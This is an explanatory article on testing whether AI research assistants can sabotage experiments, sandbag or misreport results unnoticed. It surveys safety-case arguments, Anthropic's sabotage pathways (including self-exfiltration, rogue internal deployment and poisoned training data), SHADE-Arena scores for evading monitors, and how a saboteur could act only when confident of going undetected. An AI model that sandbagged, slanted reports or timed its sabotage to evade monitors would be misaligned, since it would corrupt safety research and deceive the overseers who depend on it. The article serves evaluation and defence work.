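# Testing whether AI research assistants can sabotage, sandbag or misreport research

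## What it means to trust research because the model could not spoil it

Companies that build large AI models also use them as research assistants to write code, run experiments and draft the reports that people read before deciding what to do next. When the research is about how to make AI safe, one concern is that the assistant might prefer one answer to another and work towards it. One way developers can address this concern is to show that the model could not spoil the research unnoticed even if it tried. Researchers have begun to build tests of whether this is true of a given model.

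Suppose a safety team asks an AI assistant to find out whether a new training method makes models lie less. The assistant trains one copy of a small model with the method and one without, asks both the same few hundred questions, counts the lies, and writes a half-page report saying that the method works and recommending its use. Two people skim the code, everyone reads the report, and nobody reruns anything. The company then uses the method to train its next model.

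The assistant could have misled them by altering the experiment, for instance by giving the two copies different questions to reverse the result. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4 describes a model tampering with a few well-chosen experiments to reverse their outcome. The assistant could also have done deliberately weak work. Anthropic's examples include writing buggy code, running needlessly slow experiments and pursuing unpromising ideas, all of which look like ordinary incompetence. Or the assistant could have run a sound experiment and misreported it in the half page. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) lists faking evaluation results and plausibly omitting negative findings among the abilities that would let a model do harm inside a research team.

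All of this is research sabotage, which means deliberately making research reach wrong, weaker or later results while appearing to help. Sabotage can make a bad method look good, so that the team uses it in the next model, or make a good method look bad, so that the team abandons it. A tampered experiment leaves traces in the code or the logs, and a false summary contradicts the raw results, so a patient reader with access to these records could find evidence of either. But deliberately weak work may contain no false statements, and to recognize it the team would have to know how well the assistant could have done.

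### Testing what a model can do and what it chooses to do

The team can test its assistant for this kind of misconduct in two ways. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tells or trains it to try. For example, the team could give the assistant an old experiment, tell it to spoil the result without the reviewers noticing, and count how often it succeeds. A propensity evaluation tests what a model chooses to do when it has the opportunity to misbehave but no instruction to do so. For example, the team could assign an ordinary task that leaves room for sabotage, say nothing about sabotage, and watch what the assistant does. Either test may use a monitor, which is a person or an AI system that reads the model's actions or reasoning to spot misconduct. That reasoning is usually the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer or action.

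Success at sabotage in a capability evaluation shows that a model can do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have prompted it badly. How much a failure shows depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. In its own sabotage tests of Opus 4, Anthropic was not highly confident in its elicitation and thought it plausible that more work on the prompts would noticeably improve the model's performance. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) prefer to elicit performance by fine-tuning, which means further training on worked examples of the task. If a model still fails after that, it probably cannot do the task, at least not by the routes that the examples demonstrate.

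In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a propensity evaluation for much the same situation as the lying experiment. They placed models in a simulation of a coding assistant working inside an AI company. A second model played the human user and invented the outputs of the assistant's tools. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research concerned the tested model itself, and whether that model worked alone. Each offered chances to do the job badly, generally in ways that would leave the model under study unchanged or closer to the tested model's own values. A later AISI suite contains 297 scenarios of this kind.

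The weakness of such tests is evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently. Making the tests more realistic helps with this, but it helps less if, as Souly and colleagues suggest is possible, a model inclined to sabotage acts only when it is highly confident it won't get caught.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. A model can sandbag in research work, as in the weak work of the opening case, which damages the research. It can also sandbag in a capability test so that testers underestimate it, which damages the evidence that should have ruled out sandbagging in the research.

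### From test results to a safety case

A test score justifies trust only when someone explains what follows from it. Aviation and nuclear power use a document called a safety case to do this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and divides it into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the lying experiment, the scope might be one version of the model, working for one team, on experiments shorter than a day. The objective might be that no sabotage by the model affects a decision about the next model's training, and the evidence would include the capability tests. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. They look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step in the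 argument if true. A typical defeater is that nobody fine-tuned the model before declaring it incapable.

Buhl and colleagues record the complaint that safety cases create false assurance, since an adequate one is very difficult to write or review well, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that the practice works. Safety cases are also difficult to apply to research sabotage. The illustrative case that Buhl and colleagues sketch sets its threshold at a one-in-ten-million yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more, but a misleading research report does not directly kill anyone. The developer therefore has to describe a risk pathway, meaning a route from a model's misconduct to a later serious harm. Anthropic's pilot report examines nine pathways, starting with sandbagging in safety research and targeted sabotage of safety research. Anthropic's later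 report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists eight, starting with the same two, according to a review by METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models.

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that can support a safety case. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm in question even if it tried and nobody took special measures to stop it. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model from causing the harm, whatever it could do without them. A trustworthiness argument is that the model will behave as intended even where it could do otherwise. The fourth kind, deference, relies on AI advisers to vouch for other systems, which presupposes that someone has already shown the advisers to be trustworthy.

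In the standard form of their inability argument, a red team, people who play the attacker, lists the ways the model could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out anything on the list, and the model fails them even after fine-tuning. The developer must also show that the model will not gain the missing ability while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the model would be. Clymer and colleagues single out this last premise as hard to defend, since no red team is likely to think of everything.

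In research, inability and control are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Whether a model can spoil an experiment *unnoticed* depends on who checks its work, since a team that reruns everything will catch problems that a team that skims will miss. An inability claim therefore has to state which ordinary research practices it assumes, such as who reads the code and who sees the raw results. Checks that the developer adds specifically to guard against a misbehaving model belong to a control argument. Balesni and colleagues class control arguments as inability arguments that take the safeguards into account. One of Anthropic's central claims about Opus 4 falls between the two categories. Anthropic held that on complex tasks the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when prompted to do so. This inability protects a team only if someone examines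 the evidence the model leaves behind.

### Which part of the risk each argument bounds

Balesni and colleagues bring the arguments together in one formula. Their subject is scheming, by which they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They write the probability that a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome during its lifecycle as a product:

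P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes)

For the research assistant, the first factor is the chance that it can work out that a hidden plan would serve its goals and act on it. The second is the chance that it does so in practice. The third is the chance that the plan leads to an outcome the developer has ruled unacceptable. For research, Balesni and colleagues' example of such an outcome is a significant delay to work on aligning or controlling models.

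| Argument | Factor it keeps low | What it claims about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | P(can scheme) | It cannot reason its way to a hidden plan and follow it |
| Alignment | P(will scheme, given that it can) | Tests would have exposed a wish to scheme, or its training is unlikely to produce one |
| Harm inability | P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes) | Its sabotage would fail, or would show, without special safeguards |
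| Harm control | P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes) | Special safeguards would stop its sabotage |

No factor can exceed 1, so an upper limit on any one of them also limits the whole product. Suppose a reviewer concludes from the tests that a scheming assistant would have at most a 2% chance of getting a seriously damaging result past the team during the period of use. The total risk is then at most 2%, even if the reviewer assumes that the model can scheme and certainly will. If there is also good evidence that the chance of scheming is at most 10%, the limit drops to 0.2%. These figures are invented, and Balesni and colleagues warn that real ones would very likely be miscalibrated. The calculation still shows why arguments from inability are attractive, since the reviewer doesn't have to judge the model's goals. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues considered the science behind the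 second factor too immature for a safety case to rest on, and gave alignment arguments only a supporting role.

The third factor is hard to bound because the figure must hold for a scheming model, which may have reason to underperform on the test that produces it. Results from a cooperative model can't be assumed to apply to a scheming one. This is why Balesni and colleagues ask for evidence against sandbagging in capability tests for both inability arguments and for the control argument.

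### Why safety research is a special case

In most engineering, people discover a wrong result when something built on it fails. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research cannot rely on this. To make a model more capable, developers can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The equivalent for safety would be to release the model where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. Researchers instead have to measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from these about the system they care about.

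Bowkis and colleagues describe automated safety research as a chain. Copies of one model, Agent N, work with human researchers to produce the evidence that its successor, Agent N+1, is not scheming. If the evidence is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. A spoiled result therefore affects whether the developer trusts a model that will go on to check the next one. Research sabotage is one of the ways they expect the chain to break. If the developer has misjudged the first agent, it could undermine the research on which all its successors depend.

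When an agent proposes a flawed measure of safety, the flaw passes into all later research that optimises against that measure. In the lying experiment, an assistant that also wrote the questions would have shaped the training of the next model and, if the team kept the questions, its testing. More studies by the same model do not necessarily help, because copies with the same weights and training are likely to share their errors, so ten papers may amount to far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. Anthropic also describes a more direct route, in which a model that writes or edits training data plants examples that give its successor a goal of the model's choosing.

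Showing that a model could not sabotage a study does not show that the study is right. Bowkis and colleagues name sabotage as a danger but set it aside. Their main thesis is that agents with no hidden aim could still produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, because training on human approval favours work whose mistakes people do not spot.

### Why developers want to use models that are still limited

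If the stakes are this high, developers could keep models out of safety research altogether, but Google DeepMind does not plan to. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They find it plausible that automated research will speed up AI progress until developers have very little calendar time to notice and fix new problems, and they expect that AI may then have to do more of the safety work itself.

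Developers have reason to start using models for alignment research early, because the first safety arguments may stop holding as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that inability and control arguments both require a model's abilities to stay below some threshold. The trustworthiness argument is not ready, and according to Clymer and colleagues, important versions of it will probably require fundamental research advances. A model too limited to corrupt the work can help make those advances before anyone has established what its goals are. Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that, if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, it will be able to do the research needed to align the next one.

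Work of this kind has begun. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents test methods for training a known fault out of another model, and runs that received a research direction from humans performed no better than runs without one. Agents that work against benchmarks will not fix faults that have no benchmark. According to the paper, some faults lack one because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one, and these could become dangerous in more capable successors.

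Relying on a model's inability is also in tension with wanting it to be useful. An assistant is useful because it can run a long experiment without help, identify which results matter and write a persuasive summary, and sabotage would draw on much the same skills. In 2025 Anthropic judged Opus 4 unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. It counted this as part of its case for low concern, and noted that the same unreliability greatly restricted how widely it used the model. It is an empirical question whether a model can be capable enough to advance safety research but not capable enough to corrupt it unnoticed, and the answer may well differ between tampering with experiments, deliberately weak work and slanted summaries.

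## Turning the worry into claims that can be tested

The claim that a model could not spoil a team's research is too vague to test, because it leaves open which research, what counts as spoiling it and who is checking. To make it testable, testers have to name a harmful outcome, trace the pathways to it, list the abilities each pathway needs and choose tasks that measure those abilities. Before running the tests, they also have to decide what score would count against the claim, and under what conditions.

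### From a harmful outcome to a list of abilities

In the lying experiment, the harmful outcome could be that the company trains its next model with a method that does not reduce lying, because the assistant made the method appear to work. This falls well short of a catastrophe. The pathways in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also stop at intermediate outcomes, such as badly misdirected safety research. Anthropic expects that the overwhelming majority of the catastrophic risk from sabotage would have to pass through one of these outcomes or something similar. Intermediate outcomes are also easier to test, since testers can set up a situation in which a safety team is misled but cannot stage the disaster that might follow.

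The testers then work backwards from a reversed result to what the assistant would have to do to cause it. To reverse the result by tampering, it would have to recognize that this experiment will settle a decision, find a change that flips the outcome, get the change past the two people who skim the code, and write a report that fits the altered numbers. It could also leave the experiment alone and misdescribe it in the half-page report. That takes no coding skill, but the report has to look right to someone who glances at the raw results.

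Balesni and colleagues describe most tests of dangerous capabilities as a procedure with four steps:

1. Testers draw a capability graph, in which each node is an ability and each arrow shows that one ability depends on or influences another. The arrows never loop back to where they started.
2. They choose tasks that measure one or more of the abilities.
3. They run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can do that task.
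4. They combine these into a probability that the model has the ability they are worried about, which here is spoiling the experiment unnoticed.

Testers usually don't draw the graph or state the probabilities, which makes mistakes in the last step hard to see. If a pathway needs several abilities, a model that lacks any one of them cannot follow it, and Google DeepMind has used this argument. If there are alternative pathways, the argument holds only if the model fails on all of them.

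Multiplying scores along a pathway can also mislead. Suppose the assistant succeeds at each of three necessary steps in 20% of test experiments. The product is 0.8%, but this is correct only if success at each step is independent of success at the others. If the same 20% of experiments are easy to spoil at every step, the true figure is 20%. Testers can check by running the whole pathway and counting how often the assistant completes all three steps.

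Balesni and colleagues define sabotage of AI research as the ability to manipulate how people interpret results in AI research. Their examples include faking evaluations, omitting negative findings and manipulating a researcher's decisions about safety protocols. They list damage to models and infrastructure separately, as sabotage of AI systems.

Balesni and colleagues define research sabotage in terms of what people come to believe. This definition covers tampered experiments and slanted summaries, but it may not cover an assistant that spends three weeks on a one-week experiment and reports the result accurately. A team that copied the definition into its test plan could therefore leave out deliberately weak work, even though such work could easily cause the harm Balesni and colleagues have in mind, a significant delay to safety research.

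### Choosing tasks, conditions and a failing score

Balesni and colleagues sketch two tasks for measuring this ability. In one, the model writes an accurate summary of a research paper and another that misrepresents the findings. A human evaluator receives one of the two at random, has five minutes with the original paper, and judges whether the summary is accurate. The model passes if evaluators consistently accept the false summaries, so passing is the worse result for the developer.

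In the other task, the testers give the model a copy of the software researchers use to run evaluations and tell it to introduce a subtle problem that changes the results. A second model, which the testers trust, checks the copy for critical issues. The first model passes if the sabotaged copy gives significantly different results from an untouched one and the second model consistently misses the problem.

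A failure on either task is evidence only about the conditions of the test. The claim therefore has to specify who reviews the model's work and for how long, which tools the model has, which files and people it can reach, and how many attempts it gets.

The number of attempts matters because a model can try again after a failure that nobody notices. Suppose each sabotage attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding unnoticed, an 8% chance of being caught by reviewers, and a 90% chance of failing unnoticed. A model that keeps trying until it either succeeds or is caught will succeed with probability 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, ten times the chance for a single attempt. If reviewers caught 50% of attempts instead, the probability would be just under 4%. Testers should record unnoticed failures separately from detected ones, because a low success rate per attempt is much less reassuring when most failures go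 unnoticed.

The two sketched tasks don't define "consistently" with a number, and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar gap. In the SHADE-Arena test suite, testers told the model to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concedes that the test has no human baseline or other basis for a precise threshold.

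One of Anthropic's triggers for doubting its assessment of later models is a failure rate less than half that of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 failed 82% of the time, so a later model could succeed 58% of the time, more than three times as often as Opus 4.6, without meeting this trigger. Such a model might meet another trigger first, such as a significant improvement in reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises a related complaint, that Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could perform.

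A team can instead derive the score from the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose it will accept a 2% chance that the assistant reverses a result unnoticed. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the team needs roughly 150 test runs in which the assistant never succeeds, because an assistant with a 2% success rate would still fail 150 times in a row about 5% of the time. Seven or more successes in 150 runs would refute the claim with similar confidence, and one to six would leave it unproven. If the assistant will work on 20 such experiments and the 2% has to cover all of them, the limit for each drops to about 0.1%, and the team needs about 3,000 runs, each of which requires staging realistic research.

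Balesni and colleagues offer partial ways around this. When a model never succeeds at a task, testers can break the task into smaller steps and try to estimate the overall probability of success from those. Testers can also leave a margin for weak elicitation, as Balesni and colleagues did when they set the difficulty of their tests of whether a model can scheme at all. They would let a developer argue that a model is unable to scheme only if the model does not reliably pass more than half of the tests. A model that does better may still be unable to scheme, but the developer can no longer use the tests to argue this.

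They also work through an invented case in which a developer's inability argument fails. An agent prepares training data for other models, and the developer fears it could poison the data. Testers simulate the deployment, tell the agent to carry out a specific attack, and find that it succeeds about half the time. The developer gives up the argument and turns to safeguards.

### What a set of failures takes for granted

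Even if the model fails every task, the claim follows only under certain assumptions, including that the graph covers every ability that could lead to the harm. If the assistant could mislead the team by proposing a flattering set of questions, and nobody thought of that, its failures on other tasks don't establish the claim. Balesni and colleagues recommend putting substantial resources into searching for threats, involving diverse experts, and updating the graph as research advances. They acknowledge that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring the graph is complete.

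The tasks also have to cover the whole graph. If no task measures some ability, the testers must be confident that a model that does poorly on the existing tasks would also do poorly at that ability. This is often hard to establish, because a model that plants clumsy bugs might still write a convincing misleading summary.

Finally, the tasks have to resemble real work closely enough for test scores to predict what the model could do in use. Balesni and colleagues consider this especially difficult for tasks that involve people or large systems or take a long time, as much research does. A test might give the assistant five minutes with a stranger's paper, while in real use it might spend a month reporting to colleagues who have come to rely on it. Larger and more varied sets of tasks would help, as would scrutiny by outside experts, but Balesni and colleagues regard some mismatch as inherent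 and expect it to grow as models take on more complex work.

A team can find gaps in coverage by comparing its tasks with its graph, and can make the tasks more realistic by copying its own past projects. An ability missing from the graph is harder to find, because more runs of the existing tasks will never reveal it. All of this also assumes that the testers got the model to perform at its best.

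### Anthropic's eight pathways

A team can start its graph from the eight pathways in Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also sets these out in its company-wide report. For each pathway, Anthropic roughly rates how often a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) would have to misbehave and how complex the most difficult single act would be.

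| Pathway | What the model would do | Frequency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Perform below its ability across many ordinary research tasks | High | Low |
| 2. Targeted sabotage of safety research | Tamper with a few well-chosen experiments or insert very costly bugs | Low | High |
| 3. Code backdoors | Leave security holes that later misaligned models could use | Low | High |
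| 4. Poisoned training data | Give successor models a goal of its choosing | Moderate | Moderate |
| 5. Self-exfiltration | Copy a model's weights to an outside server and operate from there | Low | High |
| 6. Rogue internal deployment | Keep an unmonitored copy of itself running inside the company | Moderate | High |
| 7. Sabotage at other AI developers | Do similar things inside another company that builds advanced models | Varied | Varied |
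| 8. Decision sabotage in major governments | Slant the information that reaches decision-makers | High | Moderate |

Anthropic claims that these pathways, together with others with similar risk factors and mitigations, cover the vast majority of the risk. METR accepted this claim and agreed or mostly agreed with Anthropic's verdict on each pathway.

Anthropic's August 2026 report keeps the same eight pathways, with some wording changes, but gives a higher overall risk rating. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

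Some abilities matter to several pathways. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a later model called Claude Mythos Preview, assesses capabilities including opaque reasoning (reasoning that leaves no readable trace in the model's output), secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. A model that is bad at keeping secrets would struggle with most of the pathways in the table, so a team can test secret keeping once and use the result for several of them.

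### One decisive act or many small ones

The first two pathways, which spoil a team's own safety research, require different abilities. In diffuse sandbagging, each act is simple and can be as small as a wrong answer about the cause of a bug. The hard part is doing this very often while keeping the number and severity of failures in line with what people would expect from the model's other work.

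In February 2026, Anthropic judged that selective sandbagging by Opus 4.6 would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to implement a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in all critical research. It expected this protection to weaken. It rated monitoring as a weak protection. When the context makes both the reason to underperform and the way to do it obvious, the model may not reason about them at all, which leaves nothing in its chain of thought for a monitor to find. The only factor Anthropic rated as strong was its evidence that the model is not inclined to sandbag, so its case on this pathway rests more on propensity than on inability.

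Targeted sabotage takes few acts, but the model has to find an important experiment where misconduct is unlikely to be detected, and then do as much damage as possible. Anthropic says it avoids betting too heavily on any one result and investigates findings further as it relies on them more, so reversing the result of one experiment may not be enough for the sabotage to succeed. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic had already claimed strong reassurance only against pathways in which the model must carry out a long plan very reliably and evade detection.

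The two pathways need different tests. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers have a 5% chance of catching any one act of sabotage, independently of the others. A single act would go uncaught 95% of the time, but the chance that fifty acts all go uncaught is 0.95^50, or about 8%. By the fourteenth act, the reviewers would more likely than not have caught something. Anthropic argues that a handful of unambiguous detections could lead it to withdraw the model from key uses or modify it heavily. These reviewers would therefore be a serious obstacle to a plan that needs fifty acts, but they would rarely stop a plan that needs only one.

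Protection against a single act has to come mainly from the model's lack of skill. If the assistant identifies the decisive experiment 20% of the time, can then reverse its result 10% of the time, and escapes detection 95% of the time, its chance of succeeding uncaught is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.95, or 1.9%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the first two numbers, so testers need to measure those.

Diffuse sandbagging takes little skill in any individual act, so protection depends on having many chances to detect it. But a 5% chance of catching each act may be far too high an estimate when the acts look like ordinary incompetence. If reviewers recognize each one as sabotage only 0.1% of the time, a model can commit fifty and go uncaught about 95% of the time, the same as for a single act with a 5% chance of detection.

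Independence is also doubtful when the same people review fifty similar acts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reviewers can recognize this type of flaw, in which case they catch each instance half the time, and a 90% chance that they can't recognize it at all. Their chance of catching any given act is still 5%, but the chance that all fifty go uncaught is about 90%, compared with 8% if the catches were independent. The average catch rate can't distinguish these two cases, so testers have to show the same reviewers many acts of the same type and see whether the catches cluster.

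Shared blind spots of this kind are plausible. In one exercise, Anthropic instructed versions of an older model to show odd behaviors and had an automated auditor look for them. The auditor found seven out of ten. One that it missed was a passive form of research sandbagging that could be mistaken for ordinary weakness.

Correlation can also help the team, because people who catch one act can look for others like it. Anthropic expects that catching even a low percentage of targeted attempts would probably be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because it would then search for the rest and could reverse most of the damage if it acted reasonably quickly. This helps less if the model acts only once, because there is no other act whose discovery could prompt a search.

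A research assistant that could do none of this unnoticed would have to be unable to tamper, hold back over a long period, or mislead people about sound results. The table lists each of these inabilities as a claim that a test could refute. The limits and time periods are examples, and a real team would set its own.

| Incapacity | Exact claim | Who must be fooled | Score that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
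| Tampering with experiments and code | Told to reverse the result of an experiment lasting up to a day, with its usual tools and one attempt, the model succeeds unnoticed at most 2% of the time | Colleagues who read the code and logs, and any AI reviewer that the team routinely uses | Seven or more unnoticed reversals in 150 runs |
| Deliberately weak work | Told to hold back throughout a month-long project, the model cannot double the time it takes without its supervisors noticing | Supervisors who see the pattern of work over the month and the model's record on comparable tasks | Projects take at least twice as long, and supervisors flag them no more often than honest projects |
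| Misleading summaries and advice | Given sound results and told to bring about the wrong decision, the model cannot do so through its report or its answers to questions | The people who make the decision, with their usual time and access to the raw results | Readers of slanted reports choose wrongly more often than readers of honest ones, by more than a margin set in advance |

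## Testing whether the model can sabotage experiments and code unnoticed

Before testers can claim that an assistant can't tamper with an experiment unnoticed, they have to give it a real opportunity to tamper and a monitor to hide it from. In the standard design, they give the model an ordinary job, the main task, and a harmful one, the side task, and tell it to do both without arousing suspicion. The monitor then reviews what it did. For the lying experiment, the main task would be to compare the two copies of the small model and report the result. The side task would be to make the training method appear to work when it doesn't.

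The model succeeds only if it completes both the main task and the side task without being caught. The main task matters because an assistant that doesn't produce usable work attracts attention even without a monitor. Testers can check the side task by comparing the reported result with the result of a run without sabotage. The monitor usually gives each run a suspicion score, and any run that scores above a threshold counts as caught.

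Testers also need honest runs, in which the model does only the main task. A monitor that flagged every run would reduce any model's success rate to zero, making the model look unable to sabotage work unnoticed. In practice, people would soon ignore such a monitor. A success rate therefore means little unless the testers also report how often the monitor flags honest runs.

A model may have a low success rate because it can't do the side task, or because it does the task and gets caught. It may also refuse the harmful instruction or deliberately hold back, and neither is evidence of inability. Getting caught is evidence that the model can't sabotage unnoticed only if the people who rely on it will have a monitor at least as good as the one in the test.

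### Early tests on code and machine learning

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early test, a game between two models. An Attacker inserted bugs into a codebase, and a Defender reviewed its work. To win, the Attacker had to insert several serious bugs, keep them in the code for two simulated weeks, and avoid looking suspicious enough to trigger further inspection. It won about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% of the time against the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

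Anthropic had set up the game to favor the Attacker in several ways and did not consider either figure a strong sign of danger. Developers have long since replaced both models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparison between Defenders is still useful, because the Attacker was only about a tenth as successful against the better reviewer.

Another test from the same work is closer to the lying experiment, in which the assistant itself counts the lies. Anthropic had a model grade conversations for harmfulness and secretly told it to rate them all harmless without making a second model, which stood in for a human supervisor, suspicious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered the harmfulness scores, but the second model became more suspicious as it did so.

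Ward, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) moved closer to research in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT: Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* by having agents build machine-learning models. They added sabotage tasks to MLE-Bench, a benchmark of realistic machine-learning tasks. Some required the agent to implant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone can trigger later. Others required it to make the finished model generalize badly, meaning that the model fails on data unlike its training data.

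The agents made meaningful progress on the sabotage tasks, but AI monitors were generally good at detecting the attempts. Combining the judgments of several monitors worked well. The monitors had more difficulty detecting sandbagging, and Ward and colleagues warn that monitoring may not be reliable enough when the stakes are high. Their published code runs in AISI's open testing framework, so a team can repeat the tests with its own model and monitor.

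These agents were better at causing damage than at hiding it. A team that relied on this finding would be protected only while a comparable monitor was running, and would have to state this condition in its inability claim.

The sabotage in these tasks also differs from a reversed research finding because most of it damages a model, and so falls under what Balesni and colleagues call sabotage of AI systems. A team that suspects a backdoor can examine the model. When an assistant reverses a finding, the team has only a plausible number, and someone has to check how the assistant produced it or produce it again to discover that it is wrong.

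### SHADE-Arena from one model to the next

The longest series of comparable scores comes from SHADE-Arena, a suite of side-task tests with long main tasks in which the model uses software tools. Anthropic reports the scores in its system cards, its published reports on testing new models. For the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the monitor was Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model. Anthropic designed this monitor to resemble one it had previously used on its staff's coding sessions with Claude, and used the same threshold for sending a session to review.

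Anthropic ran the tests under three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned before acting and the monitor could read the reasoning. In the second, the model acted without reasoning first. In the third, which Anthropic considers less realistic, the model could plan in a scratchpad hidden from the monitor. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic switched to a stronger monitor based on Opus 4.6 and also reported scores for Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 against that monitor. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model completed the side task without the monitor flagging it.

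| Model tested | Monitor | Condition | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | No reasoning | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | No reasoning | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4 | No reasoning | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4 | Monitor reads reasoning | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4 | Hidden scratchpad | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Based on Opus 4.6 | Monitor reads reasoning | Below 1% |
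| Claude Opus 4.6 | Based on Opus 4.6 | Monitor reads reasoning | 0–3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Based on Opus 4.6 | Monitor reads reasoning | About 4–5% |

The 18% for Opus 4.6 was significantly higher than earlier models' scores under the same condition. Opus 4.6 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 26% of the time, down from 74% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic regarded this as a real improvement at stealthy sabotage. But Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessors without reasoning, the condition that produced the higher scores, so Anthropic concluded that the risk of successful sabotage was no greater than with Opus 4.5. It judged that Opus 4.6 probably could not carry out significant subtle sabotage without the sabotage often becoming obvious.

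The team usually decides whether the model reasons first, so comparing the models' best conditions makes less sense than it would if the attacker could choose. A team that had its assistant reason first and relied on a monitor to read the reasoning was less protected against Opus 4.6 than against Opus 4.5, at least by these scores.

According to METR, Anthropic said in private correspondence that its SHADE-Arena experiments had some methodological issues, which METR does not specify, and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's performance but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A later edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes a changelog through March 6, 2026, that lists corrections to several other benchmark scores but none to SHADE-Arena.

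METR also disputed Anthropic's view that the hidden-scratchpad score of 46% was roughly the most Opus 4.6 could achieve on SHADE-Arena with the best possible elicitation. METR expected that further training could produce higher scores. A determined tester might therefore get more than 46% out of the model, though the 18% may overstate how it performed in this test.

With the stronger monitor, Opus 4.6's score under monitored reasoning dropped from 18% to between 0 and 3%, though some of the drop may be due to the problems with the first experiment rather than the stronger monitor. Allowing Opus 4.6 to reason for longer made it easier to catch, and at the maximum setting it never succeeded undetected. Mythos Preview had the highest success rate of any model Anthropic had tested this way, though it was still low.

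Anthropic also checked whether refusals explained the low score, since Mythos Preview refused certain harmful side tasks more often than the other models. None of the tested models ever succeeded undetected on the tasks Mythos Preview refused, so the refusals probably didn't lower its score. A version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Anthropic concluded that the score was close to the best that prompting could achieve, and that any substantially higher ability would show only after fine-tuning, which it had not tried.

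This is a significant gap, because Clymer and colleagues prefer fine-tuning as the form of elicitation for inability arguments. Anthropic has since begun to address it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, includes SHADE-Arena again and adds a test that uses fine-tuning to elicit stealth. Anthropic considered Opus 4.8 less capable overall than Mythos Preview and did not think it raised the risk from misalignment. The risk assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also includes the model's observed covert capabilities.

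### A saboteur that chooses its moment

These tests instruct the model to attempt the side task in every run, which unrealistically favors the developer because a real saboteur could wait for an opportunity it was confident of. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 100 projects and succeeds undetected in five. If it could tell in advance which five those were and attempted sabotage only in them, it would succeed undetected every time. A 5% success rate implies that the model has few good opportunities, but doesn't measure whether it can recognize them.

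Anthropic tested this by prompting Mythos Preview to attempt the side task only when it was confident it would not be caught. Anthropic used the version of the model that performed best on these tests and refined the prompts on SHADE-Arena. With these prompts, the model attempted fewer SHADE-Arena tasks but succeeded undetected in a larger share of its attempts. With the most restrictive prompt, it attempted only one task, which the monitor consistently failed to detect.

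The same prompts failed in a second set of tests, which Anthropic adapted from LinuxBench, a set of software-engineering environments built by the nonprofit Redwood Research. The model attempted fewer side tasks but chose poorly which ones to attempt, and its success rate per attempt fell. Mythos Preview therefore showed no general ability to judge when it could get away with sabotage. But Anthropic had tuned the prompts on SHADE-Arena, so they may have failed because they suited only those tasks.

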